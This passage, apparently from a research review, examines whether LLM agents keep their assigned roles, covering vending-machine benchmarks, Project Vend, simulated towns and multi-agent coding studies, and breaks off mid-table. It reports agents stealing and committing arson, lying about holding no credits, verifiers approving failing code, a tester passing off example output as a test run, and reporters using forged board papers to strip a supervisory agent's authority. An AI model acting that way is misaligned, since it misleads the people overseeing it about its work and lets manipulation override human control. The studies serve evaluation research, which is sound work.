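The memory system is the closest thing to a direct test of what summaries lose, and the results were mixed. With summaries, the narrator broke its long-term commitments about a ninth as often as without them, but it ignored the player's latest action about twice as often. Ma and colleagues suspect that the summaries turned concrete actions into vague ones. The equivalent for an agent with a job would be remembering that it is the miller but forgetting that the baker asked for rye this morning. Nobody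 has shown that the same trade-off holds for newer models, which often write better summaries.

### A theory of drift without observed agents

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives the fullest theoretical statement of the view that risk grows over time. It proposes three causes: old and irrelevant material fills the context window, long conversations take the agent into situations unlike its training data, and the agent's outputs become its later inputs. Through the third, one wordy reply makes the next more likely to be wordy, much as in the vending-machine loops.

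The paper also proposes an Agent Stability Index, a weighted average of twelve measures grouped under consistency of responses (30%), use of tools (25%), coordination between agents (25%) and behavioural limits (20%). One of the twelve, role adherence, is the mutual information between agents and the types of task they handle, the same quantity that separates the steady village from the restless one. The index uses an agent's first 20 interactions as a baseline and gives later ones higher scores the less they differ from it. This assumes that the agent was at its best when it started. A shopkeeper that found a better supplier in its second month and changed its routine would lose points on several measures.

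In *Agent Drift*, Rath simulated 847 workflows, modelling the behaviour of GPT-4 and Claude 3 systems and taking the correct answers from the simulation's own parameters. In the simulation, drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and the task success rate falls from 87.3% to 50.6%. The decline speeds up over time because the model of drift makes it do so, and the finding that three remedies together reduce drift by 81.5% also follows from how the simulation was built. Some passages refer to 18-month observation windows and financial services data, which makes it easy to mistake the figures for field results. The figures are projections, and they are no evidence that real agents drift at those rates, or at all. The paper's list of causes is still useful as a list of things to test.

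### Project Vend

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved from simulation to a real shop. For about a month, Claudius, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its role specification, part of which Willison reproduces in *Project Vend*, cast Claudius as the owner of a vending machine and instructed it to generate profits by stocking popular products. Claudius took requests from staff over Slack. It had tools for keeping notes because, Anthropic explains, the shop's full history would have overwhelmed its context window.

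The shop lost money. Staff talked Claudius into selling goods at a loss, most famously tungsten cubes. Its lapse on 1 April bears most directly on its role. Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI's Operational Failures* describes how the agent insisted it could deliver products in person, wearing a blazer, and sent panicked messages to the building's security staff. It later resumed normal trading.

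This evidence shows little about the effect of time, because it comes from one run of one shop, with no comparison to a fresh copy of the agent doing the same work. The tungsten losses came from giving in to customers who pushed, which an agent might have done on its first day. The blazer episode came well into the run, but one odd day in a month isn't enough to tell whether the risk was growing or constant.

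The second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes, went better. The Decoder reports that the shop moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, opened in New York and London, and got a manager, another agent named Seymour Cash, to set business goals and approve Claudius's strategies. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared during this phase. If an agent had been losing hold of its job, there should have been more of these weeks, not fewer. But Anthropic kept changing the system throughout, including by adding software for tracking customers, and says that there was no clean line between the phases. The improvement belongs to the whole operation, including its human engineers, and doesn't show that any one agent became steadier.

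The manager also did not reliably keep the shopkeeper on task. The two agents' messages wandered into spiritual topics, and a headline in The Decoder has the store making money while "debating eternal transcendence". Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a trial outside Anthropic, in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, where reporters manipulated the shopkeeper into giving away its whole inventory and the business went bankrupt. One reporter produced forged board papers suspending the manager's power to approve decisions. A supervisor that runs on a similar model to the agent it oversees can fall for the same trick, as can a substitute that runs on the same model.

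The AI Village, which the organisation Sage has run since April 2025, is closer to a workplace. Several models each have a computer, share a group chat and pursue goals such as raising money for charity. It has run far longer than Project Vend's first month, and people can watch it live. Like Project Vend, it has a drawback as evidence on persistence, because Sage changes the goals and adds new models as they appear. An agent that stops one activity may simply have received a new assignment. The long record is therefore better for finding lapses than for estimating how their frequency changes over time.

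### How long newer models last

One objection is that the agents were bad at the job in 2025 but no longer are. Andon Labs says something close to this. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly* quotes the company on long-term coherence, which Vending-Bench was built to measure: "The best models don't struggle with this anymore." Andon Labs also says Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model it had seen use its memory intelligently, by going back to its notes to check which suppliers were good. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written long daily summaries in its scratchpad and never read them.

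Andon Labs' newer benchmark, *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder and longer. The agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliveries run late, trusted wholesalers go out of business and customers demand refunds. By comparison, typical coding benchmarks take about 75 turns, according to a slide in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026).

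GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard, turning $500 into an average of $15,515 ± $1,074 over five runs. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 ± $2,094, and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, averaged $8,164 ± $787. The dollar amounts are not comparable with those of the first Vending-Bench, which had different rules, but the spread shows that none of GPT-6 Astra's runs was a disaster. With only five runs, one disastrous run would have made the spread much larger. Whether the ± stands for a standard deviation or a standard error, GPT-6 Astra's worst run must have ended above $10,000, whereas the worst run of the best model in the first benchmark ended below its starting balance.

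Andon Labs also reports that the top models use tools at a steady rate through the whole year and show no signs of getting worse. This matters more than the year-end balances, because a model that did well in the first half and slackened in the second could still finish with a high balance. The finding applies to the leading models, not to all 63 on the leaderboard.

These agents still earn far less than a good human operator could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, four times GPT-6 Astra's result. But an agent that works steadily all year and haggles badly will also fall short, so the gap is mostly evidence about business skill. The same is true of the reversals between model versions. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that this newer model performed worse while behaving better.

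A second benchmark gives the reply a stiffer test. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, put one agent in charge of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, with a shared warehouse, goods that expire and a charge for every visit to a machine. They built the demand model from the sales records of a real vending company. Five recent models had three runs each, starting with 40,000 yuan:

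| Operator | Average final net assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 |
| Fixed rules for restocking and pricing | 211 | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 |

The agents ended all 15 runs with more than they started with, so no business collapsed as some had in early 2025. However, daily growth in assets was lower in days 136–165 than in days 16–45 in 13 of the runs. This is the best recent evidence for some kind of decline, but Shi and colleagues treat it cautiously because the weather, the holidays and the stock in hand had also changed. They could trace where the money went for DeepSeek's model, which earned more gross profit late in the run but spent most of the gain on warehouse rent and extra visits. The model was working harder for less, but it had not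 lost hold of its job, at least not in the way that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

The individual lapses are more informative. On day 163, an agent running on GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse held only three units in total. After receiving the errors, it sent all three to one machine. On day 168 it made the same four impossible requests and fixed the problem the same way. An agent running on Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times in 34 days. When it placed the last order, the warehouse already held 2,158 units of one product that had not sold at all in those 34 days, and the agent bought 80 more.

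These cases look like milder versions of the old loops. The agents recovered from each error at once and kept running the business, but later made the same error again. They may have lost the lesson when their context was summarized, never written it down, or not consulted the note. *AutoVend* gave its agents a notebook that survived compaction, so they could have kept such lessons there. Shi and colleagues offer the cases as illustrations and did not test what caused them.

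Real shops run by newer models have also lost money. AI Engineer reports Petersson's account of a café in Stockholm that lost 6,000 (he did not state the currency) over a few months under Gemini 3.1 Pro. Andon Labs then replaced the model with GPT-5.5, which seemed to do better. In September 2026, Slashdot carried a report that the company's AI-run store in San Francisco had no customers and was losing money fast. These poor results don't show that the agents stopped doing their jobs, since an agent can keep a shop open for months while losing money every week.

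The reply therefore holds for the leading models in the kind of job that Vending-Bench tests. They can keep a simple job going for a simulated year, and their results no longer show the old pattern of one false belief followed by permanent collapse. The reply is less certain for cheaper models and for jobs where one mistake does lasting damage, as in the interactive stories. GPT-5.2, the best narrator in the interactive-story benchmark, is about a year old, and that benchmark has no results for the models that now lead *Vending-Bench 2*.

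Staying in business can also hide a good deal of missed work. In *AutoVend*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted almost no stock and made a profit in every run, but the machine it was supposed to keep filled was empty on a quarter of all machine-days, often while suitable products sat in the warehouse.

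## The view that the model matters more than the assigned role

Every model on the *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard has the same job, yet GPT-6 Astra finished the simulated year with almost twice as much money as GLM-5.3. Akkil and colleagues draw the broader conclusion from Emergence World, their simulated town, that how often agents break the rules depends on the model they run on, not on the role they hold. The town is the best evidence for this view, with strong support for the claim that the model matters but much weaker support for the claim that the role doesn't.

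### Ten roles on four models

On every turn, the software tells an agent its profession and describes the work in a few sentences. Kade, the risk researcher, is told to take risks other agents avoid, wager its resources, propose controversial laws and publish the results. The prompt also tells all residents that their profession is "a major part of your identity". But roles don't restrict actions in this town, so the conflict mediator has the same tools as the engineer, including one for setting fire to buildings.

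Agents also have to recharge to stay alive, because their energy falls constantly and they die if it reaches 0%. Recharging costs compute credits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by periodically pitching its recent achievements to its neighbours, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give credits away or steal them.

The five 15-day runs had the same roles, rules and starting conditions and differed only in their models, with all four models present in the mixed town. The crime counts come from Akkil and colleagues' post about the project:

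| Town | Survivors out of 10 | Crimes | New articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. The Grok agents all died within about four days. The Gemini agents survived, but they kept burning buildings and fighting, and shared elaborate stories that had no basis in the town's records.

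The GPT-5-mini town failed more quietly. Some proposals came up for a vote, but nobody voted. The agents published 12 posts, compared with 249 in the Claude town, and declared almost no relationships with each other. They neglected the actions they needed to survive, and all ten died within seven days. They included a community anchor, meant to organise events and build social ties, and a resource strategist, meant to manage the flow of credits. Neither role produced any coordination visible in the results.

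Small accidents can't explain differences this large, so the model clearly matters. But all five towns had the same ten roles, so the experiment can't show that the model matters more than the role. To compare the two, Akkil and colleagues would have had to run the same models with different roles, or with none.

The prompts also differed slightly, because each one told the agent which model it ran on. An agent told it is Grok might act partly on what it has learned about Grok's reputation, though this is unlikely to explain much of the gap between ten survivors and none.

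### The risk researcher

Akkil and colleagues support their claim about roles by comparing two versions of Kade. In the mixed town, where Kade ran on Claude, 3 of its 4,122 actions (0.07%) were violations. In the all-Grok town, 3.6% of Kade's actions were violations, about fifty times the rate in the mixed town.

The comparison changes Kade's neighbours as well as its model. One Kade lived among nine other Grok agents in a town that was collapsing from within, and the other lived in a town with four kinds of model. Neighbours can make a big difference. Grok agents as a group broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.44% in the mixed one. If a Grok-powered Kade had moved to the mixed town and improved by the same factor of ten, its rate would have been about 0.34%. That is still five times the Claude rate, but over the same number of actions it means 14 violations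 instead of 3, and a single afternoon of violations could account for the difference.

Kade had an even cleaner record in the all-Claude town, with no violations in 1,826 actions. At the Grok-powered Kade's rate, there would have been about 66. Chance can't explain that gap, but again the agents around Kade had changed too. The missing comparison is a Grok-powered Kade in a town where every other agent runs on Claude.

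The mixed town also contains evidence that points the other way. Here are the violation rates of all ten agents:

| Role | Agent | Model | Violations per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource strategist | Flora | Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 |
| Behaviour analyst | Mira | Gemini 3 Flash | 3.1 |
| Conflict mediator | Anchor | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.6 |
| World explorer | Horizon | GPT-5-mini | 2.0 |
| Innovation leader | Spark | GPT-5-mini | 0.1 |
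| Intelligence specialist | Blackbox | Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.4 |
| Capability architect | Anvil | Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.2 |
| Agent scientist | Genome | Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.0 |
| Risk researcher | Kade | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.07 |
| Community anchor | Lovely | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 |

Flora and Anchor ran on the same model in the same town, but Flora's rate was 13 times as high as Anchor's. That ratio is larger than the one between Gemini agents (4.2%) and Grok agents (0.44%) as groups, so something other than the model had a large effect. It may have been the role or luck, such as which agents quarreled on the second day. Each role had only one holder in this town, so we can't tell which from the table.

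The four single-model towns could provide a better test, because each contained all ten roles, for a total of forty agents. If the rates varied more between models than between roles, that would give real support to the view that the model matters more than the assigned role. All ten agents in the Claude town had a rate of zero, and Akkil and colleagues give Kade's rate in the Grok town. They have released the logs, so others could work out the remaining rates.

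### Acting out a role with different means

The role descriptions are more aggressive than their titles suggest. The conflict mediator is told to "manufacture productive conflict" and to treat complacency as the enemy, and its listed methods include physical confrontations. The intelligence specialist's description includes the line "Take what you can". The resource strategist is told to use taxes and penalties to build an economy that punishes inaction.

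In the first-day excerpts that Akkil and colleagues publish, Flora, the resource strategist, behaves differently in the Claude and Grok towns. In the Claude town, Flora proposed an "Inaction Tax" that would take credits from stagnant agents, and the others voted it into law. In the Grok town, Flora threatened Anchor, declared that tax evaders would pay first, and stole Anchor's credits. Anchor, the mediator, had already hit Blackbox and promised to "punch the complacency out".

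Both Floras were recognisably doing the same job. In these excerpts, the role seems to have set the goal, while the model determined how the agent pursued it. The shared prompt allowed for this difference because it lists punching as a way to gain influence and then says that physical violence is criminal. One model treated the prohibition as final and the other evidently didn't. A few excerpts can't establish a general pattern, but they do undermine the use of violation rates to measure how little the role matters, because a Grok mediator that starts fights may be following its role description more closely than a peaceful one.

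The wording of a role can also matter a great deal when the model stays the same. In *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin describe rebuilding the town with only Grok agents. In one of their studies, a single agent that had been prompted into crime committed 86% to 100% of the offences.

### Nobody scored the work

Akkil and colleagues rate each town on eleven indicators: survival, crime, voting, places visited, tools used, public writing, relationships, the economy, new constitutional articles, new tools, and "soft" violations such as lying. An LLM judge flagged the soft violations, and the researchers checked them against the records. None of the indicators measures whether an agent did its role's work, so a town could have excellent scores even if its mediator never handled a dispute.

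This is the study's biggest gap on the question of role-keeping. A town can have a low crime rate even if all its agents abandon their jobs, and the GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime. A high survival rate isn't much better evidence, since an agent can stay alive by pleading for credits. Agents in the Claude town did this, and in 18 cases confirmed by credit records, an agent claimed to have nothing while holding unspent credits.

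Some of the roles have aims that could be checked against the logs. The innovation leader is supposed to achieve the highest rate of proposals, collaborations and experiments in the city, so counting proposals by author would be a reasonable start. The risk researcher is supposed to bet publicly and write up every result, and both should leave traces. The published analysis doesn't include such counts.

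It does include one detailed case. Lovely, the community anchor in the mixed town, laid 47 bricks for a monument to agents that had died, which fits its role of preserving the town's history. Lovely also published a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged tool calls, with predictions to be scored later, as part of a series of papers to which Kade contributed. That looks more like the behaviour analyst's work, but calling it overstepping would be harsh. The prompt shared by all residents describes scientific exploration as "the richest calling" in the town, and also instructs everyone to vote, post notices and explore. Agents in different roles would therefore have shared much of the same work even if each had followed its instructions perfectly.

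The agents' energy also did not depend on others doing their assigned jobs, such as the mediator settling disputes or the explorer publishing maps. Grants went to agents that impressed their neighbours, so an agent could do well through achievements unrelated to its role.

### One town per model

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and published one representative run. They say the overall character of each town was the same across runs, so the Grok collapse and the Claude calm were probably not due to chance. Figures for individual agents are much less reliable. Ten agents that fight, trade and vote together are not ten independent tests of a model, because one early punch can change what all of them do for the rest of the fortnight. The counts are also uncertain, since the violations listed by agent for the mixed town add up to 237, while the project's post gives 352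 crimes. Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about which model is best, and describe their observations as illustrations, not causal findings.

They also used cheaper models to keep down the cost of running ten agents for 15 days. The names "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" reflect this, and the Grok version does not reason before it answers. Claude Sonnet, however, is in the middle of Anthropic's range. Part of the gap between towns may therefore come from model size, or from how much the models think before acting, and not from anything distinctive about a model family. All four are now well behind the leading models.

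### Chief executives

Two other studies from 2026 look at organisations instead of towns, and both give a model the role of chief executive.

In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave five models the job of chief executive at an invented company, moving capital between its business units. The chief executive has four advisers, responsible for finance, technology, operations and marketing, who disagree and have different private information. Fixed rules score the chief executive's plan on how well it reconciles the advisers, whether it is bold enough for the circumstances, whether it takes earlier decisions into account, and whether it respects the company's constraints.

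Average scores ranged from 63.9 for Nemotron-9B to 73.9 for Gemma-4-27B, a small spread compared with the differences within single models. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 82.8 in scenarios where a company was fragile and 39.2 in those with the sharpest conflicts of interest. Qwen-Plus did best in the sharpest conflicts, scoring 86.6, and scored only 60.3 in the easy scenarios. In this benchmark, the situation seems to have mattered more than the model. But there were only 13 scenarios, and each model attempted each one once, so the scores for a single level of difficulty are based on only a few plans.

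This benchmark has role-conditioned advisers, but it can't show whether role labels produce different work. A single model works through all four advisers' perspectives and makes the chief executive's decision in one pass, so there is no separate finance chief who could neglect the accounts or start running the factory. The benchmark also has no version in which the model makes the same decision without being told that it is a chief executive.

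Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) comes closer, because it describes an experiment that varied both the model and the roles. Groups of agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tried three prompts:

- The baseline told agents to form teams and work together.
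- A second version prescribed the kinds of team, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing.
- A "CEO hierarchy" version made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

The three prompts "did not make much difference", and all produced bad games that were confusing to use and ran at speeds that didn't suit people. The five models, however, worked together in very different ways. With 80 agents, groups running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 submitted 876 and 980 sets of code changes, respectively, but merged few of them into the game, often because the changes conflicted. Groups running on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because agents within each group avoided each other's files. Only the Claude Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their changes.

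This is good evidence that the model shaped how the agents coordinated. The result about the prompts is harder to interpret. If every game is bad, the final product is unlikely to reveal whether one way of organising the agents was better. The prompts might still have changed how the agents worked, but Anthropic's charts of merging and file sharing average over all three prompts. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the chief executive handed out assignments or whether anyone carried them out, so we can't tell whether a sentence in a prompt failed to create a hierarchy or created one that didn't help.

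Other experiments in Anthropic's report suggest why a short role prompt may not work well. When 30 agents on the same model started a game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. When a group of agents each had to create something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents on one model start with very similar ideas about what to do next, and a role prompt has to change those ideas before the agents will divide the work.

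The report also includes a comparison with far more repetitions than Emergence World. Anthropic assigned three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. It ran 120 episodes per model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended when one agent locked the others out or did not end. Because the assigned job was the same throughout, this is firmer evidence that models differ in how they pursue a job, although all of these models come from one company.

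### Roles with duties, tools and dependents

Defenders of assigned roles can reply that these studies tested roles that were little more than labels. A role in a working organisation comes with specific duties, tools that others lack, and people who notice when the work isn't done. Emergence World's roles had descriptions several sentences long, not just titles, but they had no tools of their own and nobody relied on them.

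In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that spelling out the duties helps. They put eight models in senior roles that required judging other people's work. In one role, a programme chair decides whether a conference should accept a paper. Xie and colleagues gave the chair three vague reviews that opposed the real conference's decision and one detailed review that supported it. One version of the prompt gave only the role's title and the task. The other added a short list of duties, which told the chair to decide independently and to overrule a colleague who had only counted votes.

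| Share of decisions that followed the vague majority | Title and task only | With a list of duties |
|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5 (lowest) | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71% | 33% |

The choice of model made much less difference to how the chair did its job when the prompt stated the duties instead of giving only a title, with the gap between the best and worst models falling from 51 percentage points to 17. On this evidence, the model appears to matter more than the role partly because roles are badly specified. Orogat and colleagues similarly found that a job title did not improve a small model's data analysis, while a written procedure improved it greatly.

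In another task, where a committee chair reported evidence from witnesses, the list of duties did not help every model. On average, it cut how often a claim lost both of the caveats that the witness had attached from 47% to 33%, but Qwen3.5-35B-A3B stayed at about 60%, so the gap between the best and worst models hardly changed. The programme chairs also became less willing to follow majorities in general, including those with detailed arguments on their side, where agreement fell from 99% to 91%. Some of the programme chairs' apparent improvement in judgement may therefore just be a greater readiness to disagree.

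A more capable model isn't a dependable substitute for a better role specification. GLM-5.3 ranked third among the eight models on an index of general capability, but last on Xie and colleagues' combined score when its role specification was only a title. Claude Opus 5 ranked first on both.

None of these studies gave a role its own tools or made other agents depend on it while also changing the model. A village with a farmer, a miller, a baker and a shopkeeper would be enough for a first attempt. Researchers could run it four times with four models, rotating them so that each model does each job once, and then repeat the four runs with job titles alone. They would measure how much bread reaches the shop and record which agent did the work.

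## The view that agents stay at their posts but do the wrong work

On this view, most failures in work teams happen while agents are still at their posts. Agents seldom drop a job altogether. Instead, they take over parts of a colleague's work or leave out parts of their own, as the miller in the invented village does when it delivers flour every day but no longer checks it for mould. In both cases, what they hand over looks finished. The evidence comes from agents that write software together, check each other's code or make decisions from other agents' reports. It is good evidence that neglect is common, but weaker evidence that overstepping does much harm.

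### A catalogue of team failures

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had six experts read 150 transcripts of agent teams, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and name the failures they found. This produced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes. OpenAI's o1 model then used MAST to label failures in 1,642 transcripts from seven software frameworks. On a test set, 94% of o1's labels matched those of human experts, though it missed about a quarter of the failures the experts had marked.

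The main example of one mode, "disobey role specification", comes from ChatDev, a simulated software company in which pairs of agents with titles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer talk through each stage of a project. In some runs, the chief product officer ended its discussion with the chief executive before they had dealt with all of the customer's constraints. By ending the discussion, the product officer overstepped its role and left its own work half done.

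Cemri and colleagues rewrote ChatDev's role prompts so that only the superior agent could end a conversation. The success rate on 32 programming tasks rose from 25% to 34.4%, a gain of three tasks. The new prompts also told the tester to look harder for unusual cases, so the gain can't be attributed to the first change alone.

Disobeying the role specification makes up only 1.5% of the failures that o1 recorded. Missing or incomplete checks are much more common, at 8.2%, as are checks that reached the wrong answer, at 9.1%. Many agents told to verify thoroughly checked only whether the code compiled or whether any "TODO" comments remained. A ChatDev chess program passed this kind of review but was unusable.

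In a transcript from HyperAgent, another coding framework, two agents kept to their roles but neither tested the code. The agent responsible for running tests presented some output and said it was "just an example". The planner thanked it for running the test and carried on as if the code had passed.

None of the 14 modes is abandonment. The closest is "task derailment", at 7.4%, but the published examples are milder than the name suggests. In one, a maths problem asks how many people Courtney said attended a concert, and gives that figure as 48. The agent was still doing maths, but it answered the wrong question. It gave 8, the number by which Courtney had overstated the audience.

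This absence supports the view less than it seems to, because the low rate of abandonment is mostly a result of how the frameworks are built. ChatDev's software puts two agents in a conversation about one piece of work and moves on when one of them declares it finished. An agent there can only reply, so it can't leave to do something else.

### Which agents overstep

Two studies from 2026 counted overstepping directly and found rates far higher than 1.5%. In *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran ChatDev on 500 software tasks. At least one agent overstepped in 46.4% of the tasks with Qwen2.5-7B and in 43.4% with Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the overstepping happened between the chief executive and the chief product officer, the same pair as in the MAST example, while they were agreeing on what to build.

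In *Mind Your Own Role*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,200 requests for small programs and used GPT-4o to judge whether they overstepped their roles. An agent overstepped only if it did work that another role's instructions assigned to that role. Commenting on a colleague's work, or suggesting what the colleague should do, did not count. Agents overstepped in 42.67% of ChatDev tasks with Qwen2.5-7B. In MetaGPT, a similar framework built like an assembly line, the rate was 25.33% with Llama-3.1-8B. The judge seems reliable, since people who labelled 100 of the same outputs without seeing its verdicts agreed with it at least 96% of the time for each role.

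In one published case, a code reviewer is instructed only to comment and suggest revisions. The program under review is supposed to offer facts about different cultures, and the reviewer correctly notes that it doesn't. The reviewer suggests some changes, but then also writes an updated version of the program, which is the programmer's job. The conversation now contains two versions of the code, and later agents have to work out which one to use.

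Yang and colleagues also ran 2,000 other tasks with Qwen2.5-7B to see which roles were responsible:

| Framework | Role | Share of tasks in which it overstepped |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | Chief executive | 35.7% |
| ChatDev | Chief product officer | 31.9% |
| ChatDev | Code reviewer | 18.5% |
| ChatDev | Programmer | 1.4% |
| ChatDev | Chief technology officer | 1.2% |
| ChatDev | Software tester | 0.7% |
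| MetaGPT | Product manager | 19.2% |
| MetaGPT | Project manager | 15.7% |
| MetaGPT | Quality-assurance engineer | 2.1% |
| MetaGPT | Architect | 0.9% |
| MetaGPT | Engineer | 0.6% |

Agents overstep most often when they must discuss a program without producing it, while the agents that write the code hardly ever do. Perhaps training a model to fulfil requests makes it inclined to produce the finished program even when its role is to stop short of that. This explanation is untested, and it can't be complete, because the chief technology officer and architect agents also stop short of writing the program and almost never overstep.

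### Shares of failures and shares of runs

The main reason these rates differ so much from MAST's is that they measure different things. The 2026 studies report the share of tasks with at least one overstep. MAST's 1.5% is a share of all failures, and a single run can contain many failures of other kinds. Cemri and colleagues also published raw counts for two open models in ChatDev, with 100 runs each, from which both figures follow:

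| Model | Runs in which an agent disobeyed its role | Failures of all 14 kinds | Role failures as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4 | 293 | 1.4% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 45 | 801 | 5.6% |

With CodeLlama, agents broke their roles in 45% of runs, but these breaches made up only 5.6% of all failures because nearly every other type of failure was common too. A widespread problem can therefore account for a small share of failures. *MAD*, the public dataset of the MAST transcripts, records whether each of the 14 failure modes occurred in each transcript, so anyone can compute the share of runs with broken roles for the other models.

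The measured rate of overstepping also depends on how a study detects it. Zhou et al. and Yang et al. both ran ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B on the same set of program requests, but Zhou et al. found overstepping in 81.3% of tasks and Yang et al. in 42.67%. Yang et al. also covered the code reviewer role, which should if anything have made their rate higher. However, they used GPT-4o to judge what each agent did, while Zhou et al. relied on the marker that agents use to close a discussion.

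All of these models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. Yang and colleagues found less overstepping in larger models, from 55.9% of tasks for a model with about 2.5 billion parameters to 35.8% for one with 14 billion. The gap between the two models in the MAST counts is even wider. The overstepping rates are not good evidence that leading models overstep in two tasks out of five. They are more relevant to teams of small models that run on phones, the use Yang and colleagues have in mind.

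### What overstepping costs

In ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B, programs from tasks where agents overstepped scored 20.75% lower on quality than the others, and teams took 86.24% longer to finish them. This is a correlation, and a hard request could both worsen the program and confuse agents about who should do what. Longer conversations also give agents more chances to overstep, so length may partly cause overstepping. When Yang and colleagues intervened to reduce overstepping, quality rose and completion times fell, which is better evidence that it does harm.

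The quality score is crude. It averages whether the code is free of placeholders, whether it compiles and runs, and how similar its text is to the request. A program could do well on all three and still give the user wrong answers.

Evidence from newer models suggests that doing the wrong work harms a team's results less. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divided software tasks between three agents. A planner reads the full requirements, an executor edits the code on the planner's instructions, and a verifier decides whether the result passes. One experiment compared teams whose roles existed only in their prompts with teams whose permissions blocked them from doing each other's work. Verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times across 150 planned runs in the prompt-only teams, and 72 times in the teams with restricted permissions. The difference in pass rates between the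 two groups was not statistically significant.

Overstepping still occurs in newer compact models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, but it didn't measurably make the product worse in this benchmark. A verifier that fixes a bug itself may help with the immediate task, but the team loses an independent check because the verifier then approves its own work. That loss lowers the pass rate only if another agent's error gets through as a result.

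### Verifiers that approve failing work

Kim and colleagues' verifiers neglected their own job more seriously than they interfered with the executor's. In runs that tried every assignment of three models to the three roles, verifiers approved 49.4% of the failing submissions they gave a verdict on. The rate was 77% for Gemini 3 Flash, 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Verifiers rejected good work much less often, under 19% of the time for every model. An agent that depends on the verifier mostly needs to know how far it can trust an approval, and the published counts imply that more than half of the approved submissions were failing.

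Two errors explain many of these approvals. Claude Haiku 4.5 often approved a submission without looking at the executor's evidence. Gemini 3 Flash more often repeated the executor's claim that the work was complete, without comparing the work with the requirements. In both cases the verifier produced a verdict in the right form at the right time, as the view predicts.

But another 942 runs, close to half of the total, produced no verdict. Kim and colleagues attribute the missing verdicts to the verifier or to the system around it, but don't say how many belong to each. If the verifier stopped before finishing in most of these runs, then agents leave their posts more often than this view implies. Counting the missing verdicts as refusals to approve lowers the false-approval rate to 22.3%, but this is generous to the verifiers, because a verifier that never answers has not done its job either.

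It isn't clear whether a team is better off without such a verifier. In one experiment with Gemini 3 Flash on 155 tasks, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points on a scale that gives partial credit. *Global Coherence* (2026), a reanalysis of the published runs of six models on 28 tasks, found that removing the verifier lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 points. The two analyses used different scoring rules and models. Gemini 3 Flash also approved failing work more often than the other two verifiers in the comparison, so it may be a model that teams can do without in that role.

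### Three senior jobs

The fullest study of neglect is Xie and colleagues' RI-Bench, which also supplied the earlier results on programme chairs. It is based on the premise that a final answer can't show whether a senior agent did its job. A chair that weighed four reviews and a chair that only counted them may reach the same decision and explain it equally fluently. So the benchmark changes one feature of what the subordinates wrote, keeps the rest of the case fixed, and measures how the senior agent's output changes.

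The cases come from the public records of three institutions whose rules give the senior role a duty towards this material:

- At ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews, the chair must *weigh* the reviewers' arguments.
- In the US Supreme Court, the judge must *verify* what counsel say against the record.
- In a UK parliamentary inquiry, the committee chair must *relay* witnesses' evidence together with the limits that the witnesses put on it.

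The eight models played these roles in 12,392 episodes, with and without a list of duties in the prompt.

| Duty | Failure | Range across models, title and task only | All models, title and task only | All models, with duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
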